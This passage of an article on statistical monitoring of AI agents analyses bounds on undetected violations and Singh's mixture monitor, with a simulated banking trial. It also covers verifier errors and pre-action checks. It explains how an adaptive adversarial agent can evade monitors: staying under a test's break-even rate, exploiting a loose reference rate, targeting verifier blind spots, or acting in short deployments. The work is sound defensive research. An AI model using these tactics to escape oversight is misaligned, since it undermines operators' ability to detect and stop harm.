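| 2.2% | 4,560 | 9 |
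| 2.1% | 6,460 | 6 |

Total harm stays bounded as the change gets smaller, because each episode then adds less harm. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) therefore defines damage as the size of the change multiplied by the delay. Ramtin and colleagues use a more general measure, which includes this one for small changes. In this case, the largest possible damage grows with the square root of γ.

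Some of the earlier advice on setting the ARL reverses against an adversary who adjusts to it. When the violation rate rises to 10%, raising the ARL from 10,000 episodes to a million makes false alarms much rarer and increases the extra violations before the alarm only from five to about nine. Against an adversary who adjusts to the new ARL, the same change increases the worst case from 11 extra violations to about 108.

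### Why a fixed alternative allows linear growth

The square-root floor applies to the best possible test. A test with a badly chosen alternative can allow far more undetected misbehaviour, because evidence accumulates in favour of the null when the adversary stays below the test's break-even rate.

The bettor who stakes everything on a 10% violation rate has at most a 44% chance of ever detecting an agent whose rate is 4%. In at least 56% of deployments, the agent is never detected and commits an average of two extra violations per 100 episodes for as long as the operator runs it. Averaged over all deployments, the excess is at least 1.1 violations per 100 episodes, or 11 over 1,000 and 110 over 10,000. This excess grows in proportion to time, while the floor grows only with the square root of time. The adversary doesn't need to see the monitor's statistic, because a constant violation rate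 is enough.

An adversary who can see the statistic can do much better. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, computed the best strategy against such a test and found that the excess violations per episode came very close to the gap between the normal rate and the break-even rate. For the 10% bet, this gap is three percentage points, or 300 extra violations over 10,000 episodes.

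### Singh's mixture monitor

Singh's remedy is to average over many alternatives, as the bettor did by dividing the stake. The monitor works as follows:

1. The operator fixes a reference rate p₀, which the normal violation rate should not exceed, and the number of episodes H that the deployment will last.
2. The monitor places H alternatives at equal distances between p₀ and 100%, and computes a likelihood ratio against p₀ for each.
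3. After every episode, the monitor averages the H ratios.
4. When the average reaches 1/α, the operator stops the agent permanently.

As with the earlier betting tests, a normal agent has at most an α chance of being stopped, even if its episodes depend on one another.

The other guarantee concerns the harm itself. For H of at least 8, the number of violations above p₀ times the number of episodes can never exceed

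√(½H(log(H/α) + ε)) + 1, with ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀).

This bound holds for every sequence of scores, so no strategy can get around it. While there is no alarm, the average of the ratios is below 1/α, so each ratio is below H/α. One of the alternatives is very close to the violation rate observed so far. If that rate were far above p₀, the ratio for this alternative would be large, and the average would already have reached the threshold. The square root appears because, as in the floor, evidence grows with the square of the excess. The final 1 allows for the violation that triggers the alarm.

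Singh's first worked case is a simulation in which robots share a task. The reference rate is 22.5%, H is 100 and α is 5%, so log(100/0.05) is 7.60 and ε is 0.86. Half of 100 times their sum is 423, whose square root is 20.6. Adding 1 gives a bound of 21.6 violations above the 22.5 expected. Singh also computed that an ideal adversary could average at most 13.7 excess violations against the mixture, compared with 35.2 against a monitor with a fixed alternative of 88%. Doubling H to 200 raised the mixture figure only to about 19.8.

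The formula is much looser when violations are rare. For the refund agent, with p₀ at 2% and 10,000 episodes, it allows 351 extra violations, mainly because the proof uses a general inequality that is weak at low rates. One can instead calculate directly how many violations the mixture tolerates before it must raise an alarm. The table compares this number with the floor and with the fixed bet on 10%, for an agent at 4%:

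| Episodes | Floor, one unit of evidence | Most the mixture can tolerate | Fixed bet on 10%, average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 extra violations | 19 | at least 11 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 61 | at least 110 |
| 100,000 | 63 | 199 | at least 1,100 |

The mixture tolerates about three times the floor at every length, partly because it spreads the stake evenly over rates up to 100% instead of putting more of it on low rates.

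The bound is useful only if the reference rate is accurate and stays fixed. The bound covers only violations above that rate, so if the agent's true normal rate is 1.5% and the operator registers 2%, an adversary can commit another 50 violations per 10,000 episodes without affecting the bound. That is more than the floor of 20, so an accurate reference rate is at least as valuable as a better statistic. If the operator sets the reference below the true normal rate, the limit on false alarms no longer holds. The reference must stay fixed because a moving baseline would rise with a slow increase in violations and hide it.

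Singh also proves that tests before deployment cannot, by themselves, limit the harm from an adversary who keeps access to the agent after approval.

### A live trial

Singh tested the monitors on simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. A second language model acted as the adversary. It had access to the monitor's exact rule and, before each task, the current value of the statistic. The experiment used 48 matched sets of deployments, each deployment lasting up to 24 tasks. The reference rate and α were both 5%, and the fixed alternative was 50%. A separate program checked the final state of the simulated account for violations.

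| Monitor | Deployments stopped | Tasks carried out | Violations | Calculated maximum for an ideal adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 48 | 24.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| Fixed alternative | 38 of 48 | 16.69 | 4.71 | 5.92 |
| Mixture | 45 of 48 | 12.21 | 3.81 | 5.62 |

Tasks and violations are averages per deployment. The mixture allowed 0.90 fewer violations than the fixed alternative (95% interval 0.42 to 1.35). Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 control deployments without an attack, but the agent committed no violations in them, so nothing could have triggered a false alarm.

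Much of the reduction in violations comes from stopping the work. Without a monitor, half of all tasks ended in a violation. At that rate, the 12.21 tasks completed under the mixture would have produced about 6.1 violations, so roughly 5.9 of the 8.2 prevented violations would have occurred in tasks that never ran. The other 2.3 were prevented because the monitor made the adversary act more cautiously. Stopping is the right response to an attack, but an operator still has to account for the lost work, about half of the tasks under the mixture.

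The advantage of the mixture over the fixed alternative may also be smaller against a better adversary. Against an ideal adversary, the calculated difference is 0.30 violations, a third of the difference Singh measured. The trial was too short to test the square-root bound. With 24 tasks and a reference rate of 5%, the formula allows 12.4 violations above the expected 1.2, more than the adversary achieved with no monitor.

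The paper is a preprint by a single author, who has not released the code or the episode records. The live trial used one agent model, one adversary and one set of simulated tasks. The proofs do not depend on any of this, but the size of the benefit in a real deployment is unknown.

### One catastrophic act

All of these bounds count every violation equally. Twenty extra wrong refunds in 10,000 episodes may cost a company little, but one deleted customer database could cost more than all the wrong refunds the agent ever issues. An adversary who can cause that deletion needs only one episode to do it.

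Accumulating evidence does not help here, because a single violation at the start of monitoring leaves the bettor's balance at 5, far below the alarm threshold of 20. The operator could set a separate monitor to raise an alarm at the first deletion, but by then the data would be gone. A record without catastrophes is also weak reassurance. To be 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in 10,000 per episode, the operator needs about 30,000 episodes without one, or 300 days at 100 tasks a day. Even then, the inference assumes that the chance stays the same, and an adversary can change it at any time.

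A monitor can sometimes raise an alarm in time to prevent harm if the steps leading to it are recognisable. *SafetyDrift* (2026) models a run as a series of moves between risk states and estimates the chance of a violation within the next five steps. It calls a state a point of no return if that chance exceeds 85%. Its monitor typically raised an alarm three or four steps before the violation.

The method provided this warning only for some kinds of work. It found clear points of no return in research and communication tasks, but all 100 runs ended in a violation, so a monitor that flagged every run would have been right every time. It found none in system administration and code debugging, where 3% to 4% of runs ended in a violation. Operators most need warnings about rare failures, but the method had few examples of these to learn from.

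### Very short deployments

Sequential tests need several observations even when the violations are frequent, so they can prevent little in a deployment of only a few tasks.

Singh replayed recorded attacks to measure how many violations the monitors would prevent over a few tasks. In 48 deployments of four tasks, the average number of violations was 2.00 without a monitor and 1.56 with either monitor. In 50 deployments of eight tasks, it was 1.72 without a monitor, 1.54 with the fixed alternative and 1.58 with the mixture. About two thirds of the eight-task deployments ended without an alarm under the fixed alternative, and slightly more did under the mixture. The fixed alternative had a small advantage because its assumed rate of 50% was close to the true one and it put no weight on other rates.

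An operator who starts a new test for every customer or session unintentionally creates such short deployments. Pooling the sessions into one stream gives the test more observations, but an attack on one customer then contributes only a small part of the evidence.

### Scores that cannot be trusted

Singh's bounds require trustworthy outcomes. The trial had them because a program could inspect the simulated account, but most operators depend on a verifier that makes mistakes. In SafetyDrift, a judge model given each step and recent context detected 57.9% of violations but also flagged 47.1% of harmless cases.

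Suppose a verifier with these error rates scored the refund agent's episodes. At the normal violation rate of 2%, it would flag 47.3% of episodes. If the true rate rose to 10%, it would flag 48.2%, because it flags bad episodes only slightly more often than good ones. The evidence per episode would fall from 0.084 to about 0.00015. The bettor would need about 20,000 episodes on average to reach the threshold, instead of 36, even if the operator knew both flag rates exactly.

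The square-root floor also rises. At a reported rate of 47.3%, about 71 extra reports in 10,000 episodes can pass as chance variation. Each extra violation adds only 0.108 reports on average, so the adversary can hide about 650 extra violations instead of 20. An operator with a poor verifier will gain far more from improving it than from changing the statistical test.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures a verifier by its agreement with human labels on complete runs. It reports that verifiers which inspect only the final state, or a fixed selection of steps, do systematically worse on long runs. Agreement with human labels is an average over the labelled runs, but an adversary can concentrate on the cases the verifier gets wrong. If the verifier misses all of them, its scores contain no evidence of the harm. The adversary can then do any amount of harm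 without a monitor of those scores detecting it, just as no monitor can detect drift that leaves the scores unchanged.

Several verifiers can help if they fail independently. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes detectors for sensor networks in which an attacker controls some of the sensors. One raises an alarm only when L of the sensors' CUSUMs have crossed their thresholds, and another compares the sum of the L smallest CUSUMs with a threshold. An attacker who controls fewer than L sensors cannot trigger the first detector through those sensors alone, and cannot prevent an alarm if at least L of the other sensors detect the change. For agents, the sensors might be a judge model, a fixed rule and a sample of human reviews. Three copies of the same judge would not fail independently, because an input that misleads one will probably mislead all three.

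### Checks before the action

Singh concludes that monitoring alone cannot protect short deployments, and recommends limiting the agent's access and using verified checks while it runs. These measures act before harm occurs, so they do not depend on how quickly evidence accumulates.

A reference monitor is one such check. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends each tool call, works out what state the system would be in afterwards, and compares that state with a written policy to decide whether to allow or block the call. If the refund agent tries to pay back more than the customer spent, the monitor can stop the payment on the first attempt, without an estimate of the agent's violation rate. It can enforce only what the policy covers, and it must predict the effect of the call correctly.

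Government advice is similar. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agentic AI with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the guidance recommends isolation, strict control of privileges, continuous monitoring and continued human approval of high-impact actions.

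Access limits complement sequential monitoring by capping the loss from each violation. Suppose the refund agent can pay at most $50 per episode without a person's approval. The mixture monitor allows at most 61 extra violations over 10,000 episodes, so an adversary who exploits wrong refunds can take about $3,050 in 100 days beyond the normal losses. If the payment limit were removed, the same number of violations could cause an unlimited loss. Without the monitor, the adversary could take up to $50 in every episode, or $500,000 over the same period.
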